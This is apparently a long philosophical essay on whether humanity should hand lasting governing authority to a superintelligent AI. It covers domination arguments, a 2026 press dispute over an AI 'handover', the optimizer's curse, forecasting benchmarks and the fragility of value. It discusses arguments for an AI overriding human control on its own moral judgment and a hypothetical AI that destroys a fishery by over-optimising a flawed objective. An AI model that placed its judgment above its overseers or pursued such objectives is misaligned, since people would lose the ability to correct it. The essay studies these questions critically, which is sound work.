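A superintelligence challenges Estlund's view more than any human expert does, because its superiority might be obvious. After thirty years of accurate flood forecasts, hardly anyone in the river basin could reasonably deny that the AI understands rivers. People there could still reasonably deny that it knows whether cheaper heating for two million people justifies submerging a village, and accurate forecasts would not settle that question. Estlund's objection would lapse if every qualified point of view came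 to accept the AI's moral judgment as well, because his test makes the AI's authority depend on what people can accept.

A stricter objection comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that equates freedom with not being under anyone's arbitrary power. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Philip Pettit's version, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in their choices and nothing forces it to respect their interests as they see them. Even a kind dictator who never interferes for the worse dominates his subjects. To be free, people must be able to contest their ruler's decisions and, in the end, remove the ruler. A superintelligence they could not remove would therefore leave them unfree, like a kind owner's pets.

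Sparrow admits that an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people pushes these ideas "to their limits", but maintains that it would still dominate them because it could harm them if it wanted to. Making the AI incapable of wanting to harm people might solve that problem, if anyone could do it, but would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of their interests. Sparrow sees some merit in an AI that carries out people's decisions and leaves the deciding to them, but rejects the idea because people could not overrule a superintelligence that stopped obeying them. On that reasoning, a sovereign with flawless values would still be open to the charge of domination, but a reliably corrigible AI might not be.

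Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument may prove too much. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could also interfere in human lives, and people could not remove God either, so anyone who accepts the argument should apparently hope that God does not exist. Someone who would welcome such a God has to reject one of Sparrow's premises, and may then have less reason to object to a friendly AI. The comparison is a fair test of whether domination is always bad, but it gives less support to installing an actual AI. God is good by definition in this example, whereas inspectors would have to establish an AI's goodness from evidence that doesn't settle what it values or how it reasons.

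In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill raised a different concern, about how being ruled well affects people. He imagined a good despot with the superhuman abilities needed to run a whole country, and concluded that the result would be "a mentally passive people". An AI might really have those abilities, but the people it governed would still become passive, which would also make them less able to notice when the AI was wrong.

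### Who else gets a say

Bentham's Bulldog answers that refusing a handoff could deny a voice to far more beings than a handoff would, because almost all future beings that can feel are expected to be digital minds, meaning conscious minds that run on computers. If humans keep control, they may ignore those minds' interests altogether, and they could prevent a handoff only by denying digital minds political rights. Granting those rights would be one way to carry out the handoff, since digital minds would eventually outnumber humans and make nearly all the decisions. Bentham's Bulldog sees this as continuing the liberal tradition of extending rights.

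The essay also proposes a compromise in which humans keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. It questions whether a say in government matters for its own sake, since societies already let elected representatives make most decisions and do not let children vote. If participation is valuable because it leads to good decisions, better decisions could make up for losing it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that even if participation has some value of its own, the gains from a handoff would outweigh the loss, and estimates that at least billions of beings would benefit greatly for every human who lost a say.

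If digital minds will exist and have interests, the point about them is serious, but it supports giving them votes, which is very different from giving power to a single AI that no electorate can remove. The comparison with representatives has a similar weakness, because voters can dismiss representatives. Children are a closer parallel, but most children eventually get the vote, while adults under a permanent AI government would not get it back. The estimate of billions also assumes that the AIs would judge digital minds' interests correctly, so it cannot show that people should hand over power to an AI whose judgment is still in question.

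Bentham's Bulldog adds that if excluding people from power is wrong, AIs better than humans at moral reasoning would realise this and act accordingly. That would be reassuring if their reasoning were as good as supposed. It would also mean that a good enough AI might refuse to govern.

### The public dispute of November 2026

The argument reached the general press on 25 November 2026, when the news outlet Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). The article reported, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also listed public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want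 to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values.

Supporters of this outlook compare it to self-driving cars. Once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. But a government can still take a self-driving car off the road, so the comparison supports delegating a task more than giving up the power to take it back.

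An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Executives at other AI companies had already criticised the idea of a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted people to have "agency over the future". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, but that not all of them thought it was good.

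Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy, which would be unjustified even if it made decisions more efficiently. His argument is close to Estlund's because neither depends on the ruler making mistakes.

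Amodei argued that the Axios report blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they spoke of human control while building much the same products. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

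Some of those remarks fit his distinction better than others. Driving a car is a task, but deciding how to distribute a society's resources is much closer to governing it. The 2024 essay described the latter only as a possibility, though. Mills also reported Amodei's view that people will often want "to stay in charge", even where an AI would decide better.

None of the executives publicly defended giving an AI lasting authority to govern, and Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month. They differed more over whether ordinary automation might lead to one anyway. Castro also quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose greatest fear is that within five to twenty years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. Limiting AIs to completing tasks rather than governing offers little protection against that. They could complete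 every task exactly as asked while people gradually lost the understanding they would need to ask for anything different.

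## Does greater intelligence remove mistakes about the world?

The power to correct a governing AI matters less if the AI is hardly ever wrong. But even a ruler far better at predicting than any person may make mistakes about the world, such as the reservoir AI's flood estimate, although these look easier for greater intelligence to remove than mistakes about what is good.

### Why mistakes might disappear

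A superintelligence could follow every river gauge and land record in the basin at once, while a human planning office works from summaries. It could test a new flood model against a century of records in an afternoon. It could also correct for errors that people know about but rarely avoid, such as sticking with a first guess or underestimating how long a project will take.

One reader of *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a blog post of January 2025, expects mistakes to "almost completely disappear" above some extreme level of intelligence. The reader argues that such an AI would simulate the world instead of just fitting curves to data. This would take much less evidence, because a simulation can contain millions of identical parts that are all described by the same few numbers. The AI could simulate atoms to learn how molecules behave, use a simpler model of molecules to simulate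 cells, and carry on up to people and then the world. The one exception the reader allows is that an AI cannot simulate a smarter AI without in effect building it.

The argument assumes that the world is made of interchangeable parts, which is true of atoms but not of the basin's two million residents. A simulation also needs to start from the actual state of the world, and in chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors in measuring that state grow quickly. If these errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the useful forecast by only about twenty days.

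These limits leave plenty of room for an AI to outdo people. A commenter on another post, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, believes that there is "ample headroom" above humans and that a superintelligence would not know everything. The commenter objects to treating these as one question. The limits of a governing AI's knowledge matter more than they may seem to, because the AI would act on its predictions at a scale that no human forecaster does.

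### Harder problems and new failures

The January 2025 post predicts that mistakes will continue because an AI that has mastered one set of problems will move on to harder ones. In replies to readers, the author distinguishes "knowing-that", or stored information, from "knowing-how", the ability to do something successfully. Stored information reduces the number of failures needed to learn a skill. But people got most of that information by trying things and writing down what happened, so an AI that attempts something radically new has no such record.

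One reader asked how much a superintelligence's fallibility mattered, since Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error and people are still vastly superior to chimpanzees in any conflict. The author agreed that a superintelligence could dominate people, but said that its fallibility made it more dangerous because it might also kill them by accident while attempting some very advanced physics. The people in the basin would have to live with the consequences of whatever the AI attempted, whereas chimpanzees are not harmed by an error in number theory.

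Another reader thought that existing data contain a lot of unused know-how. A superintelligence might do the equivalent of a thousand years of thinking and then make a hundred first attempts at once, only one of which has to succeed. That could well be enough to invent a new material. But this method is a poor way to govern a river basin, because there is only one river and the residents would have to live through the failed attempts.

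A well-meaning AI would presumably try to keep its failures small. It could build one weir on a minor tributary, wait five years and count the fish. According to the post, an AI aware of its own fallibility might even become reluctant to do some of what people ask. Small trials are probably the best answer to the problem of learning from failure, but they miss effects that appear late or only at full scale. For example, a fish population that can get around one weir may still die out once ten are built.

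### Predicting people who respond

Governing differs from forecasting the weather because a ruler's policies change what people do. Suppose 500 houses stand on a flood plain where the yearly chance of a flood is one in fifty, so that floods damage an average of 10 houses a year. The AI builds a levee that cuts the chance to one in two hundred and expects the average to fall to 2.5. But the land now seems safe, and over the next decade people build another 2,500 houses there. The average rises to 15, higher than before the levee.

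A good enough AI would foresee the building, but to do so it would need a model of how people respond to its policies. Most of its evidence about people comes from before it governed them. Once they believe a superintelligence is looking after them, they may take more risks or stop keeping their own records of the river.

The AI's forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. If it predicts a water shortage in August, farmers may plant less and prevent it. The AI therefore has to look for a forecast that will still be right after everyone has heard it, and there may be more than one. For example, a bank fails if the AI announces that it will, because depositors withdraw their money, but survives if the AI announces that it is sound. Either forecast would come true, so the AI is setting policy when it chooses between them.

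Acting on a forecast also prevents the AI from getting some of the evidence about whether the forecast was right. After it builds the levee, it can't observe what would have happened in the basin without it.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if an AI's estimates are right on average, the policies it chooses will tend to turn out worse than it estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens to anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. An option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high.

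The proof is short. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, which means that the errors in each one average out to zero.

1. The chosen option is worth no more than the option that is truly best.
2. On average, the truly best option's estimate equals its true value.
3. That estimate is never higher than the chosen option's estimate, because the agent picked the highest.

On average, then, the chosen option is worth no more than its estimated value, and less if errors ever change which option ranks first.

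Smith and Winkler illustrate this with three options that are all worth exactly zero. If the errors in the estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With thirty such options, it averages about 2. The effect is smaller when the options really differ, because the best option then often has the highest estimate because it is actually better. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler reported that they had overstated this reduction. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first reported, even though the agent picks the best option 73% of the time.

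A governing AI would compare many more policies than three. Suppose it compares 100, whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its errors in estimating them have the same distribution. The variances add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen policy's estimate averages about 1.41 × 2.5, or 3.5. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from error, so the chosen policy's true value is on average half its estimate, or about 1.8. The true value of the best of the 100 policies averages about 2.5.

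The AI in this example still does much better than picking a policy at random, which would be worth 0 on average. But it expects about twice the benefit it gets, and it may have accepted harms, such as flooding a valley, because it expected that larger benefit.

Greater intelligence can narrow the gap between the chosen policy's estimated and true values by making the estimates more accurate. If the standard deviation of the errors falls to 0.1, the gap almost vanishes. But a more intelligent planner can also think of more policies, and choosing from more options widens the gap. With a million options and errors of the original size, the chosen policy's estimated value averages about 6.9 and its true value about 3.4. The AI achieves more than before, but it also overestimates its achievement by more.

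### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian approach, which combines each estimate with prior beliefs about how good such options usually are. In the example with 100 policies, a Bayesian AI knows that half of the variation in its estimates is error, so it halves them all. It picks the same policy as before but now expects 1.8, which is what it gets on average. This removes the bias, although the AI still misses the best policy much of the time.

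The correction can also change which policy the AI should choose. Suppose a familiar policy has an estimate of 1.5 with an error of 0.5, and a novel one has an estimate of 2 with an error of 2. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1, the AI should keep 80% of the first estimate and only 20% of the second. The corrected estimates are then 1.2 for the familiar policy and 0.4 for the novel one. So a well-informed Bayesian has a purely statistical reason to be wary of untested policies.

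This fully corrects for the curse if the AI's assumptions are correct, but the bias returns if they are wrong, however good the AI's motives are.

In the same example, suppose the AI believes that its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 when the true figure is 1. Its estimates have a variance of 2, and it attributes 0.25 of that to error and the other 1.75 to real differences between the policies. It therefore keeps seven-eighths of each estimate and expects 3.1 from a policy worth 1.8. It can't detect the mistake from the estimates, because small errors and large real differences can produce the same variance as large errors and small real differences.

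Smith and Winkler and a similar article a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post. This method uses the whole set of estimates to help decide how much to correct each one. That helps, but it still needs some independent information about the size of the errors. The AI could estimate each policy's value several times and see how much the answers vary, but they could all share a mistake. The flood forecasts would, for example, if they all relied on records from before the forests upstream were cleared. To find a shared mistake, the AI has to compare its estimates with results.

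The distribution of errors matters as well as their typical size. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose 99 out of 100 estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, but one in 100 comes from a faulty model, perhaps one that omits something important, and has errors with a standard deviation of 10. An AI that assumes all its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 will reduce every estimate by a fifth and pick the highest.

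| Policies compared | Chance that the winner comes from a broken model | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 32% | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 0.2 |

Comparing more policies helps at first and then does serious harm, because a long enough list almost always contains a broken estimate that is higher than all the sound ones. An AI that knew some of its models were broken would distrust the most extreme estimates and pick a policy with a more modest one. The fault is easy to spot in this example because the highest of 1,000 estimates is usually around 15, while hardly any policy's true value would exceed 5. It would be much harder to detect a broken model that made a policy look only somewhat better than its rivals.

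How well a superintelligence could avoid mistakes about the world would depend on how well it knew the limits of its own models. Nobody can test that directly yet, but there is evidence from current AI systems in medicine and forecasting.

### What a medical test shows

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*, and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The benchmark presents a case step by step, and the doctor or AI decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. It was designed this way because multiple-choice tests can make a model look more competent than it is, according to an earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). Such tests may not reveal that the model settles on an answer too early or sticks with its first idea.

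EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%. Microsoft tested individual physicians, not teams of specialists. The cases were simulations, so the study did not measure whether patients would do better.

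This is strong evidence that more capable AI makes fewer mistakes. On the hard cases, physicians with references were wrong 64% of the time, while the AI was wrong 17% of the time. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that, according to the study's data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with Microsoft's system adding to it.

The AI was still wrong on about one hard case in six. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 字母榜, describes one way this happens. A patient had leg weakness, frequent falls, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve disorders, ordered one test after another and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO has one model play five doctors, including one whose job is to challenge the others. It identified scurvy as a possible cause because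 the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, and confirmed it with a blood test for vitamin C.

A governing AI could also use a challenger, and probably should. But the challenger helped where a blood test could settle the question during the case, and the benchmark has to consist of cases that somebody eventually solved. Before it builds a weir, the basin AI can't order a test to find out whether the weir will ruin a fishing town, and there may never have been a similar case. The study shows that intelligence removes many errors where answers exist and tests are quick. That is a reason for optimism about the parts of government that work that way, such as finding leaks in a dam.

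### What forecasting contests show

Forecasting is closer to governing, because nobody knows the answers in advance. Forecasts can also be used to measure *calibration*, which is how well a forecaster's confidence matches its record. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting, combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

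AI forecasters have improved quickly. On the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, where lower scores are better, a model released in October 2024 scored 0.117 and one run a year later scored 0.102, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, were still 0.017 ahead. By July 2026, the institute had found several systems statistically indistinguishable from them, as reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

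Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from the superforecasters' side, objects that the benchmark's human forecasts date from a single round in 2024. The complaint is fair, but a live contest has since given much the same result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is by de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company and had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville now thinks it is close.

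AI is now about as good as the best human forecasters at the questions in ForecastBench, and may soon be better. But ForecastBench takes many of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and gives the forecaster the market's current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 forecasters and, after allowing for the number of tests, found that none beat the price they had been given. On those questions, a forecaster could have matched or beaten nearly all its rivals by copying the price, but a ruler considering an unprecedented policy has no such price.

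Good average calibration can hide errors on the questions that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The study concerns collective forecasts, not AI in particular, but anyone who judged an AI ruler by its average record could miss similar biases.

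Most contest questions are also about what will happen, whereas a ruler mainly needs to know what would happen under each of several policies. It can observe the result of only the policy it chooses, and for policies such as moving a town or damming a river, that result may take decades to appear.

Errors about rare disasters are especially hard to detect from a forecasting record. The reservoir AI put the yearly chance of a flood at 0.001 instead of 0.02. That error would worsen its expected Brier score on that question by (0.02 − 0.001)², or about 0.0004. This is roughly a fortieth of the improvement AI forecasters made on ForecastBench in a year, so it would hardly affect the AI's ranking.

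## How exactly must the AI's values be right?

The river basin lost its fishery because the AI treated survey scores as a complete measure of well-being, and better forecasts would not have corrected that mistake. The AI was partly right, since people do care about being satisfied. So we need to know how much a ruler can get wrong about what is good before its rule goes badly.

### One missing value

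Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* argues that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He imagines a mind with nearly every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people most enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend or made a discovery when it has done neither. Yudkowsky also imagines a machine that pursues everything people value except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. He is unsure whether such a machine is possible.

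Yudkowsky thinks several of the possible omissions would be ruinous, though not all of them. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, an entry on an online forum about rationality and AI, compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which does not reach someone 90% similar to the friend. The entry distinguishes this fragility from complexity, the claim that no short list of rules can sum up what people care about. Something can be complex without being fragile, just as a dish with a long recipe may be fine without one of its spices.

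The complexity of human values looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2009. A contributor to the forum discussion *Constitutional AI Alignment* argues that a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing already understands human morality in all its detail, so developers need only a fairly short description that points to the right part of what the model knows. But the description might point to something slightly different from what its writers meant, and the harm would then depend on how hard the AI pursues it.

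### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of the fragility claim in a simple mathematical model. They describe the state of the world, s, by L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. People's utility, U(s), goes up whenever any attribute does. Resources are limited, so a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, rules out having a great deal of everything. Each attribute also has a minimum value. People give the AI an objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the AI keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as possible.

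The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its floor. The AI lowers these attributes without any ill will, because doing so frees resources it can use for something in its objective. If one were still above its floor, the AI could get a higher score by lowering it slightly, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the AI to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the four levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can fall below zero.

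| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | AI's score | People's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The AI's work helps at first, because revenue and engagement were too low. Anyone who judged it by its record up to the midpoint would want to give it more power. Its score keeps rising after that, but people become worse off and end up with less than they started with.

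The loss in this example is limited because nothing can fall below zero. The main theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. For any level of utility, however low, complete optimisation eventually pushes people below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true of every incomplete objective, provided that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set. Loosely, this means that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns help to meet this condition, because more revenue eventually adds little, while the resources it takes would do more good elsewhere.

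The theorem depends on some strong assumptions. In the model, lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources that the AI can use, but in the river basin many things people value, such as their songs, do not get in the way of a dam. The model also assumes that the objective never changes, that the AI pursues it to the limit, and that the AI has no other connection to what people want. An AI that sincerely wanted people to fare well might treat its objective as a guess and leave alone whatever it did not understand. Its good motives would then help a lot, but the basin AI had no such doubts about its survey.

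Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. In the first, the AI keeps constant every attribute that its objective omits. With a suitable objective, any rise in its score is then a real gain for people, but the AI would have to protect things that nobody has told it about. In the second, people regularly revise the objective, each time choosing the attributes on which extra resources would do the most good. In the example, they would begin with revenue and engagement and stop the AI when all four attributes reached 5.

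Regularly revising the AI's objective is guaranteed to help only if the AI changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it. The AI must also be efficient, sacrificing attributes the objective omits only when the freed resources advance the objective. Without that second condition, the AI might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain before the first review, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. Regular revision suits a task-limited AI, which stops for review anyway. A sovereign that never let people revise its objective would lose the benefit, even if its original objective had been the best anyone could write.

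### Wrong weights and more power

Even a complete list of what matters is not enough if the AI weighs the items wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of an AI that runs a restaurant, cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. It can buy expensive ingredients and serve fewer, better meals, or buy cheap ones and serve more. Every combination at the limit of what the budget allows is the best choice under some weighting of the two goals, including the one where satisfaction is zero. The owners may have expected a compromise because they trained the AI to care about both. The basin AI made a similar mistake about the drowned village, when it counted both the villagers' homes and everyone else's heating but weighed them wrongly.

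A mistake in the objective can do more damage if the AI is more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures, in bits, how much information an objective carries about what people want. It proves that unless this amount is astronomical, a capable enough AI that maximises the objective causes a catastrophe. People would be better off if the AI ignored the objective and left things about as good as they are now. The paper also proves that, however few bits people can convey, some objective would make things better than they are now if the AI's capabilities are limited enough.

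An AI with limited powers might do well using the satisfaction survey to choose which clinics to repair. If it controlled every river, it could raise the score in ways nobody thought of when writing the survey. Carlsmith's concession about fragility applies to the second case, in which an AI pursues slightly wrong long-range aims very hard.

Harder optimisation does not always backfire, though. Suppose the AI's score for each option is the option's true value plus an error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that the result depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme true values. If extreme errors are comparatively rare, the highest-scoring options are still good. If they are more common, selecting harder eventually stops helping, and if they are more common still, it makes the result worse. The faulty flood models had a similar effect, but river gauges, which can reveal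 errors in those models, can't reveal a mistake about the value of a village.

### The future as a product

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse approach the problem from the other direction in their 2025 essay *No Easy Eutopia*. They ask how much of the best achievable future people would get if they made several moderate mistakes. In one simple model, the value of a future is the product of a series of factors, each between 0 and 1:

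V = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

A factor of 1 means that the future is as good as possible in that respect. If there are ten factors and the future scores 0.8 on each, its value is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. It has lost nearly nine-tenths of the possible value without doing badly on any factor. To keep even half the value, it would need to average about 0.93 on each factor. A single very low factor is just as damaging. If nine factors are perfect and the tenth is 0.05, the total is 0.05, much as in Yudkowsky's examples of one missing value.

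Multiplying the scores makes sense when one thing determines how much another is worth. The value of a large population, for example, depends on how good the lives in it are, and a world of machines without consciousness may have no value however much they achieve. Multiplying makes less sense for goods whose value doesn't depend on other goods. If one valley has lost its fishery, the music in the next valley is still worth hearing. Averaging the ten scores would give 0.8 instead of 0.11, so much of the reason the model's result is so low is the decision to multiply.

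MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish views on which most good futures are nearly as good as possible from views on which very few are. On a view of the first kind, for example, there is little left to gain once everyone is healthy, free and reasonably happy, so an AI that governed by a slightly mistaken theory could still do almost as well as possible. On other views, value keeps growing as more resources go to exactly the right use, and a slightly different use may produce almost none of it. They conclude that only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value, unless people make a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best ones.

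### How many people should there be?

Two well-meaning rulers could disagree widely about population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. Suppose an AI can use the same resources to support either one million people with a welfare of 100 each or ten billion people with a welfare of 1 each. A life with zero welfare is neither good nor bad for the person living it, so all these lives are worth living, though those in the larger population are barely worth living.

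Bentham's Bulldog contrasted the total view with a critical-level view, which subtracts a threshold, here 5, from each person's welfare before adding up the results. The average view divides total welfare by the number of people.

| Theory | Value of one million lives at 100 | Value of ten billion lives at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Average view | 100 | 1 |
| Critical-level view | 95 million | −40 billion |

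On the total view, the smaller population is worth 1% as much as the larger one, while the average view reverses that ratio. On the critical-level view, the larger population is bad, and over 400 times as bad as the smaller one is good. Changing the invented numbers would change the size of these gaps but would not remove the disagreement. An AI that sincerely wants people to fare well could hold any of these theories.

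An AI that governed two million residents for a few years might never face such a choice. One with lasting authority over the whole world would influence how many children people had, whether they settled other planets and how many digital minds they created.

Until then, the theories might agree on nearly everything the AI did. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, describes two hypothetical moral views that each rank improvements to the world by priority. Both lists begin with ending easily cured diseases and extreme poverty. Eventually they diverge, and pursuing a nearly ideal future on one view rules out a nearly ideal future on the other. An AI could therefore govern well by everyone's standards for decades while holding a theory that most people would reject if they saw its eventual consequences.

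### How people could still reach a narrow target

A narrow target is not necessarily hard to hit. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet powered flight is common because engineers aimed for it. An AI that sincerely wanted to do good would at least be aiming for the right target, though further reflection might not show it what that target is.

Trade could help even if people never agreed. Suppose most people want a fairly ordinary utopia, while a minority wants as much total welfare as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. A single use of resources can sometimes satisfy two views, as in a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity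 survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. The arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* raised that estimate to between 5% and 10%.

Such bargains work less well when both sides want ever more of the same resources. They fail completely if one side thinks what the other wants is bad. Suppose the two populations in the table each get half the resources. On the total view, the outcome is worth slightly more than half of the best result. But on the critical-level view, it is still worth about −20 billion, because the half with the larger population does far more harm than the other half does good.

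Trade also requires several parties with something to offer. Forethought lists concentrated power among the main obstacles, since the right moral view is less likely to have a supporter among a few powerful people. A sole governing AI is an extreme case of concentrated power. It could set resources aside for views it rejects, but only if its own values led it to. However, a single ruler might prevent the threats that can come with bargaining. For example, a group that does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from a group that does, and the harm from carrying out even a few such threats could outweigh the gains from trade.

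The AI's values can also be much less accurate if there is an upper limit to how good an outcome can be. Suppose that using a share r of all resources well is worth r/(r + 0.001). Using 1% of them well then achieves about 91% of the maximum, even if the AI wastes the rest. On this view, an AI with a mistaken theory of the good could do nearly as well as possible by reserving a small share of resources for other people's ideas of the good.

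This works only if the other 99% is wasted and not used for something terrible. A limit on how good the future can be doesn't imply a limit on how bad it can be, and on some views no amount of happiness elsewhere makes up for great suffering. Forethought considers views that cap the value of good things but count bad things separately. On those views, the future would probably be worth nothing or less if people used even a small but meaningful share of its resources to carry out threats.

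The product model cannot give a future a value below 0, because it multiplies numbers between 0 and 1. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, since two terrible features would multiply to a positive value. The model needs a separate term for harms, subtracted from the product. If ten factors at 0.8 produced 0.11 and the same future contained suffering that counted for 0.3, its value would be −0.19. The victims might be digital minds that an AI wrongly believed to be unconscious, or wild animals that it spread to other planets because it valued nature. A well-meaning ruler whose values were mostly right could therefore leave the world worse off than if it had no ruler.

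### A hundred moral questions

All this might suggest that no person's values are accurate enough either. A 2026 post titled *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* explores that idea with a simple model and explains why an AI might do better. In the model, a correct account of morality consists of 100 yes-or-no items, and each person has a 10% chance of being wrong about each one. The average person gets 90 right. The chance of getting all 100 right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Any two people disagree about 18 items on average, and neither can tell from the disagreement who is wrong.

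But if people make their mistakes independently, a majority vote on each item removes nearly all of them.

| Number of voters | Chance that the majority is wrong about a given item | Chance that the majority is right about all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 42% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 97% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 99.99% |

An AI that learned morality from the writing of millions of people might do something similar. It could reason as people do at their best, without getting tired or making the errors peculiar to any one person. The post's author treats this as a plausible argument for letting a future Claude act on its own moral judgment, but does not accept the conclusion.

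The vote cannot correct errors that most people share. Suppose that 80% of people are wrong about three of the items, perhaps because the truth would be inconvenient for nearly everyone. A large electorate will almost certainly get those three wrong, even though a single voter might get them right. The majority then gets 97 items right and the average person about 88, so an AI that copied the majority would still be a much better guide than most people. But if value is fragile, 97 may not be enough. If each wrong item halves the value of the future, the three shared errors leave only an eighth of it. An average person in charge, with 12 errors, would leave about 0.02%.

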